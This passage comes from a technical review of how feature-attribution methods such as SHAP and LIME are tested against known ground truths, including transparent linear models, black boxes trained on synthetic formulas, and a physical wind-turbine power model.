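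Jacovi and Goldberg identified an assumption in the literature that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The two ways of squaring a sum are a counterexample even when "same predictions" means on all inputs, unless "reasoning" means only the function computed. When "same predictions" means on the data, which is usually all anyone can check, $g$ and $h$ are very nearly a counterexample, because they use different gauges but predict almost alike. With a correlation of exactly 1, they would predict identically on every recorded hour.

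On that assumption, a faithful method must explain $g$ and $h$ alike if the gauges are perfectly correlated. This is hard to accept as a test of faithfulness, because it would penalise marginal SHAP for correctly reporting which gauge each model uses and favour conditional SHAP, which gives half the credit to a gauge the model ignores.

Rawal and colleagues start from nearly the opposite principle, that explanations should reveal differences in mechanism between models that make similar predictions. They add that an explanation should not depend on how the model behaves away from the data. These two principles conflict when gauges are perfectly correlated. The models have different mechanisms, but someone who can run them without seeing their internals can detect the difference only by testing inputs that never occur.

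The other half of the assumption, that the same reasoning gives the same predictions, holds if "same reasoning" literally means the same calculation. It can fail when an analyst treats similar attributions as a sign of the same reasoning. The models $f$ and $g$ rely on the same single input in the same direction, and most people looking at a ranked list of features would conclude that they reason alike, but their predictions differ by a factor of two.

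## Tests in which the analytical model is itself explained

An analyst can work out the attributions of simple linear models such as $f$, $g$ and $h$ by hand. For a large network, the analyst has only the attributions that an explanation program returns, which may be wrong. To measure the program's error, the analyst can run it on a model whose correct attributions are known, such as a logistic regression, and compare the two sets. Both sets explain the same model, so the predictions are identical and a mismatch can't come from a difference between models.

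The size of the mismatch works like the error margin of a measuring instrument. Let $\phi$ and $\psi$ be the correct attributions of two models, and $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\psi$ the ones the program returns. By the triangle inequality,

$$\bigl|\,\lVert\hat\phi-\hat\psi\rVert-\lVert\phi-\psi\rVert\,\bigr|\ \le\ \lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert+\lVert\hat\psi-\psi\rVert.$$

If the program can be off by 15 kilowatts for each of two turbine models, and the measured distance between them is 25 kilowatts, the true distance could be anywhere from 0 to 55. Errors that affect both models in the same way are harder to notice, because they make the models look more alike than they are. In the extreme case, a method that ignores the model and returns the input values would show perfect agreement between any two models.

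### The blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama uses the term "blame problem" for being unable to tell whether a poor score is the fault of the explanation or of the model. The problem affects most ways of testing explanations. One common test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. In his example, LIME correctly attributes a network's classification of a photograph to the bird's body, but the network still classifies the image as a bird after the body is blanked out. LIME therefore scores poorly, although the network may just be unreliable on altered photographs.

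Another test adds a little noise to the input and checks whether the explanation stays nearly the same. But the model's output can change sharply near a decision boundary, so a correct explanation may have to change too. In other tests, people try to predict the model's output from its explanations, and they may fail because they misunderstand the task. A correct explanation can also fail tests that use black boxes trained on known formulas, as noted earlier.

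A transparent model avoids this because the correct attributions come from the model itself, whether or not it learned its task well. Testing on such a model can also catch errors that don't lower fidelity. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example like the perfectly correlated gauges, in which an explanation reproduces every prediction but names the wrong feature. Anyone who can read the model will see the mistake. One of the paper's experiments uses interpretable models as the "black boxes" for this kind of check.

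But there is still something besides the explanation method that can be at fault, namely the definition of a correct attribution.

### Correct attributions for a logistic regression

A logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=w_0+\sum_{m} w_m x_m.$$

The probability is not a sum of one term per feature. However, dividing it by the probability of the other class gives $P/(1-P)=e^{z}$, and taking logarithms gives

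$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=w_0+\sum_{m} w_m x_m.$$

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) take each term $w_mx_m$ as the correct contribution of feature $m$ and call it a model-intrinsic additive score. They do the same for Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. A feature's score in that model is the logarithm of the ratio of its value's likelihood in one class to its likelihood in the other.

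The explainer has to run on the log-odds too, as Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) noted in an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*. A contribution of 2 on the log-odds scale can raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 or from 0.88 to 0.98, depending on what the other features contribute. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) likewise requires all the methods it compares to explain the same function, which for its neural network is the output before conversion to a probability.

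Rahnama and colleagues illustrate the scores with a logistic regression trained on the logical AND of two binary inputs. Both weights are 0.422 and the intercept is 0.69. At the input $(1,0)$, the log-odds are $0.69+0.422+0$, so the scores are $(0.422,0)$. These parameters give a probability above 0.5 for all four possible inputs, so the model has not learned AND. Its scores are still well defined, which is the advantage of taking them from the model rather than the task.

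*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that provides logistic regressions and neural networks trained on eight datasets, along with six explanation methods to test on them. Rahnama and colleagues point out that its ground truth for logistic regression is instead the vector of weights. In the AND example, that would be $(0.422,0.422)$ for every input, even where the second feature is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. They object that the weights describe the model as a whole, while LIME and SHAP explain single predictions.

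The choice of reference largely decides which method wins. For the earlier example $f(x)=3x_1+x_2$ at $(1,4)$, where both features have a mean of 1, three references are available:

| Reference | Value | Method that matches it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, $w_m$ | $(3,1)$ | Gradient |
| Model-intrinsic scores, $w_mx_m$ | $(3,4)$ | Gradient times input |
| Centred scores, $w_m(x_m-\bar x_m)$ | $(0,3)$ | SHAP |

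It is therefore unsurprising that gradient methods came closer than LIME and SHAP to OpenXAI's ground truth for logistic regression.

Model-intrinsic scores have their own weakness, because they depend on where a feature's zero lies. Suppose a linear model has a weight of 0.1 per degree of temperature. At 20 °C the score is 2. If the analyst records the same temperature as 293 kelvin, the score becomes 29.3, and the intercept falls by 27.3 to keep every prediction the same. The SHAP value does not change, because it is based on the temperature's distance from the average.

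### Results for linear models

Rahnama and colleagues trained linear regressions on 20 datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 others. They tested LIME, KernelSHAP (an approximate version of SHAP), and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the model-intrinsic scores.

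| Model explained | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

They conclude that LIME and SHAP pass the test for linear regression but often fail it for the two classifiers. Scores also differ widely within datasets, which the averages don't show. On the Adult census data, LIME's explanations of the logistic regression ranged from the best possible score to the worst.

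The drop from 0.92 to 0.212 is puzzling, because the log-odds of a logistic regression are just as linear as the output of a linear regression. Rahnama and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have more complex decision boundaries, or that LIME and SHAP do worse because they fit linear models to probabilities. But in their experiments both methods explained the log-odds, not probabilities.

The types of features in the datasets may better explain the results. Six of the 20 classification datasets have only numerical features, and the published figures for those six average 0.84 for LIME and 0.68 for SHAP. For the 14 with at least one categorical feature, both averages are about 0.01.

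For SHAP, at least part of this gap probably comes from the reference. The study standardised numerical features, so their means are about 0 and $w_mx_m$ is close to the SHAP value. But it turned each category into a column of zeros and ones, whose mean is not 0. If such a column has a weight of 2 and is 1 for 40% of loan applicants, an applicant with a 0 has a model-intrinsic score of 0 but a correct SHAP value of $2\times(0-0.4)=-0.8$. With many such columns, a perfect SHAP calculation could get a poor score. This may not explain the whole gap, since LIME's scores fell too. Also, when Rahnama and colleagues gradually converted numerical features into categorical ones in synthetic data, the scores for logistic regression declined only slightly.

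The gap between SHAP and LPI for linear regression (0.920 versus 0.677) is also hard to attribute to the methods. In a linear model, replacing $x_m$ with values from other rows, as LPI does, changes the output by $w_m(\bar x_m-x_m)$ on average. This is the SHAP value with its sign reversed, and the study compared absolute values, so the two methods should have scored the same on the same data. The difference must come from the data each method used or from the calculation.

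Such settings are easy to overlook. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* uses a version of SHAP that is exact for linear models, even with 32,768 features. But it still fixes the size of the reference data, because the software would otherwise replace a larger set with 100 random rows without warning. A standardised feature's average over 100 random rows is typically off by about 0.1, which shifts the feature's SHAP value by about a tenth of its weight.

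These results give a fair idea of how far the software's output can depart from a stated reference in ordinary use, but they provide little evidence about whether SHAP or LIME is wrong in principle.

### Models with curved effects and interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, adjust for these differences in definition before scoring. They study models of the form

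$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where each $f_j$ uses a small set of features $D_j$, and its output is the correct contribution of that set. They add the average true contribution back to SHAP values. LIME's coefficients apply to standardised data, so they convert these to the original units and multiply them by the feature values.

With these corrections, SHAP's explanations were almost perfect for models trained on data about house prices, reoffending and home loans. For each dataset, the researchers trained a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves, and a set of small neural networks whose outputs are summed. SHAP's average cosine distance from the correct contributions, where 0 means the same direction, was at most 0.003 for all six models. It was 0.049 for an image network for handwritten digits. LIME's distances ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

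Some of LIME's error may again come from how a contribution is defined. If a feature's true contribution is $x^2$, it equals 9 at $x=3$. A line fitted very close to that point has slope 6, so the coefficient times the value is 18, and the intercept makes up the difference. Wider neighbourhoods give other slopes. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that different LIME weightings yield different attributions.

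Interactions need another adjustment, because SHAP and LIME give one number per feature and a term such as $x_1x_2$ involves two features. Carmichael and Scheirer's matching algorithm groups features that share a term, then compares the sum of their attributions with the sum of the correct contributions. On 2,000 randomly generated formulas, every method's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions, and the number of features per interaction. SHAP did best overall, but the averages cover different formulas because SHAP produced explanations for 91% of them and LIME for only 39%.

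The authors conclude that all the methods eventually fail, especially when features interact. For SHAP, the failure must come from errors in calculating the values. SHAP values are linear in the model, so each group can be treated as a separate model. By local accuracy, the group's attributions then add up to its output minus its average output. Exact marginal SHAP values would therefore match the reference perfectly once that average is added back, however complicated the interactions.

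One of their examples is

$$x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+\frac{x_4}{x_1},$$

where SHAP's average cosine distance was 0.492. All the terms fall into one group, so exact values would have had a distance of 0. The likely sources of error are the approximation and the estimated baseline, which is hard to pin down for a function that grows without limit near zero.

Comparing sums also makes the test lenient. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, an explanation would get a perfect score whether it gave the whole contribution to $x_1$, split it equally, or credited $x_1$ with 100 and $x_2$ with −99. In most deep networks nearly all the features interact, so they would form a single group and the test would check only local accuracy. Carmichael and Scheirer recognise this problem and report a separate measure of how finely the groups match.

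They also tested whether methods gave more accurate attributions when those attributions summed more closely to the model's output. The rank correlation between closeness and accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across the datasets and models. So even for a single model, attributions that reproduce its predictions are not reliably accurate.

### One reference for different models

Rawal and colleagues object to scoring against a ground truth on other grounds, arguing that it can reward the same explanation for different models. They propose three principles for scoring explanations:

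- **Local contextualization:** when the input changes, the score should not always favour the same explanation.
- **Model relativism:** when the model changes, the score should not always favour the same explanation, even if the predictions are similar.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score of an explanation for a realistic input should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic ones.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, say that using the same reference for every input to a model, such as the model's weights, violates local contextualization, and that using the same reference for every model on a given input violates model relativism. An outline of the "correct" region of an image is a reference of the second kind, because it stays the same whichever pixels the model uses.

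In the earlier linear example, the weights change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.3. The explanation $(0.9,0.1)$ gets a perfect score for both models on any measure based on ranks, signs or top features.

A reference derived separately for each model and input partly avoids this problem. At the input $(1,2)$, the model-intrinsic scores are $(0.7,0.6)$ for the original model and $(0.5,0.6)$ for the other, so $(0.9,0.1)$ has the right order for the original model but not for the other. But this happens only when the second feature is between 1.67 and 2.33 times as large as the first. If the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, that is about 9% of inputs. For the rest, a rank-based score is still the same for both models.

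A measure that is sensitive to size can distinguish the two models. Their references differ by $0.2|x_1|$, so the distance between them is zero only when $x_1$ is zero. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the ground truth changes with the model while the scores stay the same, and gives weights of $(0.99,0.01)$ and $(0.02,0.01)$ as a more drastic case. The objection is therefore strong against fixed references and rank-based scores, but much weaker against distances from model-intrinsic scores. Rawal and colleagues instead propose AXE, a test that needs no reference and scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output.

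### From simple models to networks

A method can score perfectly on linear models and still fail on a network. Gradient times input equals $w_mx_m$ for every linear model, so it would get a perfect score in Rahnama and colleagues' test. But in the earlier levelling-off example, $1-e^{-5x}$, it misses nearly all of the effect at $x=1$. Akhavan Rahnama accepts that success on interpretable models doesn't show that a method will succeed on black boxes.

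Rahnama and colleagues see their test as a way to reject some methods early, arguing that a method that fails on simple models is very unlikely to be accurate on complex ones. This is reasonable if the failure is real, but a poor score may come from the reference rather than the method. More complex models also aren't always harder to explain. On all three of Carmichael and Scheirer's tabular datasets, LIME was more accurate for the neural networks than for the additive models made of smooth curves.

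An engineer comparing a network with a physical formula can still use the design by first running the explainer on the formula with the same inputs, reference data and settings. This measures the explainer's error on the formula, which is one of the two errors in the triangle inequality. Its error on the network remains unknown unless the explanation can be calculated exactly, which depends mostly on the number of features. With three features, as in the wind turbine study, SHAP involves only eight sets of features, so a program can evaluate them all for any model and a given set of reference data. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so the program has to sample them, and a small sampling error on the physical formula doesn't guarantee a small one on the network.

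## Black boxes trained on data from a known formula

Researchers train a black box on outcomes calculated from a known formula and compare its attributions with the formula's. This tests whether a black box that has learned to predict like a formula also has similar explanations, which tests on transparent models can't show. Because researchers can generate as much data as they like, they can often bring the black box's predictions very close to the formula's and then check whether the explanations are also close.

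*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about what the trained model does. The experiments below mostly judge explanations against the formula that generated the data, so they are open to the blame problem.

### Deriving the correct attributions

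Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, simulated the task of predicting a region's climate from global sea surface temperatures. Each input is a map of 458 grid cells, and each cell holds a temperature anomaly, meaning a departure from the seasonal norm. The researchers drew the maps from a normal distribution whose correlations match real monthly observations. Their formula is additively separable, which means that it is a sum of functions of one cell each:

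$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458}),\qquad C_i(0)=0.$$

Each $C_i$ is a piecewise linear function with random slopes, and neighbouring cells have similar functions. Since no term involves two cells, setting cell $i$ to zero changes the output by exactly $C_i(x_i)$, whatever the other cells contain. This change is the cell's correct attribution when the baseline is a map with normal temperatures everywhere.

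Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million maps, far more than a climate scientist would normally have, and trained a neural network on 900,000 of them. Its $R^2$ on the rest was slightly above 99%. They argue that the formula's attributions are a fair benchmark only if the network reproduces the formula almost perfectly, and they accept that small discrepancies will always remain.

A 2026 paper, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, still uses this reasoning. Its networks classify geometric shapes placed on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Because their accuracy is about 99%, the paper assumes that they rely on the shapes and not the backgrounds. This is an inference from similar predictions to similar explanations, but the earlier bounds for dependent features support it only under conditions that correlated temperatures may not meet.

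### More accurate models usually had closer explanations

Mamalakis and colleagues also fitted a linear regression, whose $R^2$ was only 65%. They explained the network and the regression with gradient times input and correlated each explanation with the correct attributions across the map. The average correlation was about 0.8 for the network and 0.55 for the regression. Gradient times input is exact for a linear model with this baseline, so the regression's lower correlation comes only from the difference between the regression and the formula.

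Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, compared more kinds of model on 100 physics equations. For each equation they generated 1,000 training and 30 test points, all without noise. They trained ten kinds of model, including linear regression, a single decision tree, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Two of the ten, ITEA and Operon, perform symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data.

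Aldeia and de França got the reference attributions by running each explainer on the equation itself. This avoids the mismatched definitions that complicated some tests on transparent models, because SHAP values for a network are compared with SHAP values for the equation. They measured similarity by the cosine between the two sets of attributions and by their squared distance divided by the variance of the equation's attributions across features.

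The two symbolic regression programs made the most accurate predictions, and their explanations were the closest to the equation's with every explainer except LIME. Linear regression, its sparse variant lasso and the single decision tree predicted worst. Aldeia and de França conclude that the quality of a model's explanations correlates with the quality of the model, but that the model also has to be flexible enough to capture the equation's properties. Random forests and boosted trees, for example, approximate smooth curves with steps, and their explanations were less accurate and less stable.

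Symbolic regression has an advantage partly because ITEA or Operon recovered the exact equation in about 40% of cases. A model identical to the equation gets the same attributions as the equation from any explanation method that depends only on the function. LIME is probably an exception because its random sampling can give different answers for the same function. LIME's scores were similar for all ten kinds of model, so its own errors may have hidden the differences between them.

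A high cosine similarity between explanations is weak evidence that a model is accurate. For individual predictions, nearly every combination of model and explainer had a median cosine close to 1, including combinations with inaccurate models. Aldeia and de França also compared global importances, which for SHAP are the average absolute attributions. SHAP's median cosine was at least 0.99 for every kind of model, but importances assigned at random scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Absolute values are never negative, so the cosine cannot fall below 0 and can be high even when the importances are wrong. If the true importances of three features are 1, 2 and 3, even the reverse ranking of 3, 2 and 1 has a cosine of 0.71.

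### Good explanations of bad models, and the reverse

Aldeia and de França also tried four harder formulas that researchers use to test symbolic regression. Two of them show how far explanations and predictions can come apart:

$$\text{Korns-11: } 6.87+11\cos(7.23x^3),\qquad \text{Pagie-1: } \frac{1}{1+x^{-4}}+\frac{1}{1+y^{-4}}.$$

The Korns-11 data contain five features, but the formula uses only one. The table gives median results, with cosines for explanations of individual predictions.

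| Formula and model | Mean absolute prediction error | Cosine, Integrated Gradients | Cosine, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korns-11, ITEA | 7.67 | 1.00 | −0.48 |
| Korns-11, Operon | 7.26 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Pagie-1, ITEA | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.61 |
| Pagie-1, Operon | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Always predicting 6.87 for Korns-11 would give an average error of about 7.0, so ITEA's model was worse than a constant. Yet its Integrated Gradients explanations pointed in the same direction as the formula's, so an engineer could not have told it apart from ITEA's excellent model of Pagie-1 by the cosine alone. The squared distance did reveal a problem, since it was about 50 times the variance of the formula's attributions.

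ITEA's result for Pagie-1 under SHAP is the reverse, with almost no average prediction error but explanations that point mostly the wrong way. Aldeia and de França infer that a model can be perfect on the test data without behaving exactly like the true formula. That may be right, but the mismatch is suspiciously large. The squared distance between the SHAP values was 0.24, so one of the two attributions must have differed by at least about 0.35. By the $2\varepsilon$ bound, exact SHAP values can differ that much only if the predictions differ by at least 0.17 on some input that SHAP queries. The published figures are consistent with ITEA's model having such errors in places that barely affected its average error, or with the two SHAP calculations using different reference data or approximations.

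### Direction and strength

Applied researchers usually have no formula and hope to learn about the real relationship from a model's explanation. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% of them, and 16.1% of those in the leading journals, treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world. For example, an analyst might say that a feature increases customer churn when the attributions show only that it increases the model's predicted churn.

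To find out how often such conclusions would be right, Wang and colleagues ran simulations, which they describe most fully in the March 2026 version of the paper. They created 81 datasets by combining three settings of each of four properties:

| Property | Settings |
|---|---|
| Number of features | 10, 20, 30 |
| Strength of correlation | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Squared terms in the formula | 0, 5, 10 |
| Interaction terms in the formula | 0, 5, 10 |

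Each dataset has 5,000 cases. The formula multiplies each term by a random coefficient between −1 and 1 and sums the results, and a little noise is added to the total. A case is positive if the noisy total is above zero. For each dataset, the researchers searched several families of models, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, and kept the best performer in validation. They then compared that model's explanations with the formula in two ways.

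**Direction alignment** is about whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome. Let $G$ be the formula and $e_j(x)$ the explainer's attribution for feature $j$. Change that feature by $\delta$, leave the others alone, and call the new input $x'$. The explanation is aligned for this change if

$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl(e_j(x')-e_j(x)\bigr)=\operatorname{sign}\bigl(G(x')-G(x)\bigr).$$

The score is the share of changes for which this holds. Where the true change is negligible, the attribution only has to stay nearly the same. For SHAP, the changes range up to three standard deviations either way. For LIME, the coefficient gives the direction, and the change is a tenth of a standard deviation. Guessing would score about 0.5.

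**Strength alignment** measures how closely the model and the formula agree on which features matter most. Wang and colleagues rank the features by average absolute SHAP value, once for the model and once for the formula, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. They do the same with LIME coefficients. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and random rankings would average 0.

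Even a perfect model with exact SHAP values can lose points for direction, because the formula's side of that comparison isn't a SHAP value. Take $G=x_1+x_1x_2$, with independent features that have a mean of 0. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1+\tfrac12x_1x_2$, since the two features share the interaction equally. If $x_2=-1.5$, raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers the outcome by 0.5 but raises the SHAP value by 0.25. The signs disagree whenever $x_2$ is between −2 and −1, which happens about 14% of the time if $x_2$ is standard normal. Strength alignment avoids this because it uses SHAP on both sides.

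Average alignment was high on both measures, and SHAP did better than LIME on direction. But some datasets scored far below the average. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment both fell to about 0.5, which for direction is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues emphasise these failures because an analyst with real data has no formula to check against and can't easily tell which explanations are wrong.

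### Why accuracy is not enough

Wang and colleagues next trained models on each dataset, three in each of four accuracy bands between 70% and 90%. More accurate models tended to have better explanations. SHAP's direction alignment rose by an average of 0.104 with each five-percentage-point band.

Wang and colleagues then compared the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. A feature's importance rank typically varied across these models by about 10% of the number of features, and sometimes by much more. In one dataset with 20 features, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it eleventh. At most one of those ranks can be correct, and accuracy doesn't help us choose between them. They conclude that high accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" for explanations to match the formula.

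The claim that accurate predictions are insufficient for accurate explanations is well supported, but calling them "necessary" is too strong if taken literally. A classifier that adds a large constant to the formula's log-odds labels every case positive, so it is right only half the time in these balanced datasets. The SHAP values of its log-odds still match the formula's exactly, because the constant changes only the baseline.

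Noise in the outcomes also limits accuracy, so a model's accuracy can be low even when its predictions are close to the formula's. In a demonstration with simulated app downloads, Wang and colleagues' boosted-tree model was only 72% accurate, which they attribute partly to this noise. An analyst should compare a model's accuracy with the highest achievable on the same data, which is usually unknown outside a simulation.

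Of the properties that Wang and colleagues varied, correlation between features reduced alignment the most. Squared terms and interactions also reduced it, and the number of features made almost no difference. Correlation had this effect even though the procedure correlates only one pair of features, including in datasets with 30 features. Real business data usually contain many correlated features, so the simulation may understate how much correlation reduces alignment in practice.

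At the highest setting, though, the two features are identical, and no method could recover their separate effects. If the formula contains $0.9x_1-0.4x_2$, for example, only the combined effect, $0.5x_1$, can be learned from the data. A model that gives each feature a weight of 0.25 predicts perfectly but has the wrong direction for $x_2$. The test for direction changes one feature and holds the other fixed, which never happens in the data. This is the most extreme form of the earlier problem with the two anemometers. An average over all three settings therefore combines cases where no model could reliably succeed with cases where a better model might have.

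### Agreement among equally accurate models

An analyst without a formula can still train several good models and check whether they agree. Wang and colleagues tested whether this helps identify untrustworthy explanations, using the ten best models for each dataset. They measured prediction agreement as the share of cases to which two models give the same label, and explanation agreement as the Spearman correlation between two models' rankings of the features by average absolute attribution. They averaged each measure over all pairs of models, then correlated the average with alignment.

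| Explainer | Type of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

These figures are correlations, not levels of agreement. The 0.792 means that when good models ranked the features similarly under SHAP, their rankings also tended to be close to the formula's. The 0.088 means that agreement on labels barely predicted whether the rankings were right. Explanation agreement accounts for about 63% of the variance in SHAP's strength alignment, and prediction agreement for less than 1%.

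For direction under SHAP, the paper's table shows a slightly higher correlation for prediction agreement (0.344) than for explanation agreement (0.326), although the text describes explanation agreement as consistently more informative. With only 81 datasets, a gap this small could easily be chance, so the two are probably about equally useful there, and neither is very useful. Comparing explanations has a large advantage only for strength.

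Some of that advantage comes from the measures Wang and colleagues use. Explanation agreement and strength alignment are both rank correlations of average absolute attributions. If all ten models' rankings are close to the formula's, they must also be close to one another. When several features are almost equally important in the formula, small errors reorder them and lower both scores. Prediction agreement has no such connection to strength alignment. It also has less room to vary, since two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of cases.

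There is also a more substantive reason for the difference. Prediction agreement fell mainly when the formula had more interactions and squared terms. The only significant association for explanation agreement was a small one with feature correlation, which was also the main cause of misalignment. Two models can divide credit between correlated features differently and still predict mostly the same labels, so the ambiguity appears only in their explanations.

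Agreement can still mislead when all the models make the same mistake. If ten models each split the credit equally between two identical features, their explanations agree perfectly even if the formula uses only one of them. Wang and colleagues therefore treat low agreement as a warning but do not claim that high agreement proves an explanation correct. They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means.

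It is less clear whether averaging the ten models' explanations helps. The main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, but the appendix reports a significant decrease, so the experiment provides no good reason to expect an improvement.

### A different rule or a misreported one

When an explanation doesn't match the formula, we can't tell from that alone whether the black box learned a different rule or the explainer misrepresented the right one. A close match is also ambiguous, because an explainer can produce similar explanations for different rules. For the two anemometers, conditional SHAP values were almost the same whichever one the model used.

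Extra information can sometimes show whether a mismatch comes from the explanation method or the network. Occlusion, one of the methods that Mamalakis and colleagues tested, sets a single cell to zero and records how much the output changes. On their formula, this gives exactly $C_i(x_i)$, the correct attribution. On the network, occlusion's results had an average correlation of only about 0.8 with the correct attributions. Occlusion involves no sampling or approximation, so the shortfall must come from the network. Despite an $R^2$ above 99%, the network responded differently from the formula when a single cell changed.

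The likely cause is again correlation between neighbouring parts of the ocean, which tend to be warm or cool together. A map with one cell reset to normal is therefore unlike the training data. The network can give too much influence to one cell and too little to its neighbour with hardly any effect on its predictions for realistic maps.

*The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by strengthening the correlations in such maps and training several networks on each formula. Explanations varied more between networks as the correlations grew, and the results suggest that the networks had learned very different patterns for the same task. Combining neighbouring cells into larger blocks brought the explanations substantially closer to the formula's. One would expect this if the networks had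 learned roughly the right influence for each region but divided it wrongly among the cells.

In other cases the error clearly comes from the explainer. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained a network on 450,000 images to decide whether circular or square frames cover more of a picture. It was just over 99% accurate on new images. Relative to a blank image, each pixel of a circle should count towards the answer "circles" and each pixel of a square should count against it.

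For the example images, the correlation with these attributions depended heavily on the explanation method. It was 0.1 to 0.2 for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, 0.5 to 0.6 for Integrated Gradients and an approximate form of SHAP, and 0.8 to 0.9 for another version of relevance propagation. The predictions were identical throughout, so the network can't have caused these differences. The version with the lowest correlation gives every frame in an image the same sign, which has to be wrong for a network that weighs circles against squares.

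However, the method with the best score may not give the most faithful explanation. A network could also estimate each frame's area from its outline, with the same accuracy. Its correct attributions would then be concentrated at the edges, and a method that reported this would score worse than one that spread the credit evenly over each frame.

Researchers can learn more by running the explainer on the formula as well as the network. *VARSHAP* (2025) does this with simulated patient data, explaining both trained networks and programs that calculate the generating functions directly. These programs are transparent models with no training error. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) runs SHAP on the process that generated its data to get reference values for a forecasting network, but warns that the network may have learned different patterns.

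*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that attributions derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only when researchers pair the data with handcrafted models, because an imperfectly trained model is not guaranteed to match those attributions. This is sound advice for testing explainers, but handcrafted models are not trained, so they cannot show whether a trained black box that predicts like the formula also works like it.

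Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the trained model's behaviour directly. They remove a component of the input, such as the wings from a simple picture of a bird, and take the change in the model's output as the component's true importance. Because the data are synthetic, they can do this without leaving an unnatural gap. Comparing these importances with the formula's would show whether the model had learned a different rule, and comparing them with the explainer's output would show whether the explanation misrepresented the model. Both comparisons still depend on defining importance as the effect of removing one component at a time. For example, if an alarm sounds when either of two sensors is triggered, and both are triggered, removing one changes nothing. Both sensors therefore get an importance of zero, while SHAP splits the credit equally between them.

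## Learned models compared with physical models on measured data

Outside simulations, the true formula is unknown, and a physical model used as the reference has its own errors. The wind-turbine study by Letzgus and Müller also includes the turbines' measured power output, so we can compare explanation similarity with accuracy as well as with the physical model's predictions.

The data are ten-minute averages logged over two years by four 2-megawatt turbines at one site. Letzgus and Müller removed incomplete records, stoppages and periods when the operator limited the output, which left about 50,000 records per turbine. They used one year for training and the other for testing. They trained five kinds of model: a linear regression fitted separately to several ranges of wind speed, a polynomial version of it, a random forest, a small neural network with two layers of three neurons each, and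 a large one with layers of 100, 100 and 50 neurons.

### The physical model and the reference point

The physical model starts from the manufacturer's power curve, which gives the turbine's output at each wind speed under standard conditions. Below a minimum wind speed the turbine produces nothing. Output then rises steeply until the generator reaches its rated power, and stays level because the blades turn to shed excess power. Letzgus and Müller corrected this curve for air density and turbulence according to an international standard, without fitting anything to the turbines' records.

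The density correction replaces the measured wind speed $v$ with

$$v_\rho = v\left(\frac{\rho}{\bar\rho}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average density that the curve assumes. The wind's power is proportional to $\rho v^3$, so air that is 6% denser than average has the same effect as about 2% more wind.

Turbulence intensity is the standard deviation of the wind speed within ten minutes, divided by its mean. The correction averages the power curve for perfectly steady wind, $P_0$, over a normal distribution $n(v)$ with that mean and standard deviation:

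$$P = \int_0^\infty P_0(v)\,n(v)\,dv.$$

Turbulence raises average power where power rises with the cube of wind speed, because gusts add more than lulls take away. A turbulence intensity of 0.1 raises the average by 3%. Near the rated power, turbulence lowers the average because gusts can't push the output above the maximum but lulls still reduce it.

Letzgus and Müller explained all the models with Shapley values. They set unknown features to their lowest values in the training data, whereas most earlier wind studies had used the averages. A turbine produces almost nothing in the lightest wind, so the attributions add up to nearly the predicted power, and an engineer can read them alongside a power curve.

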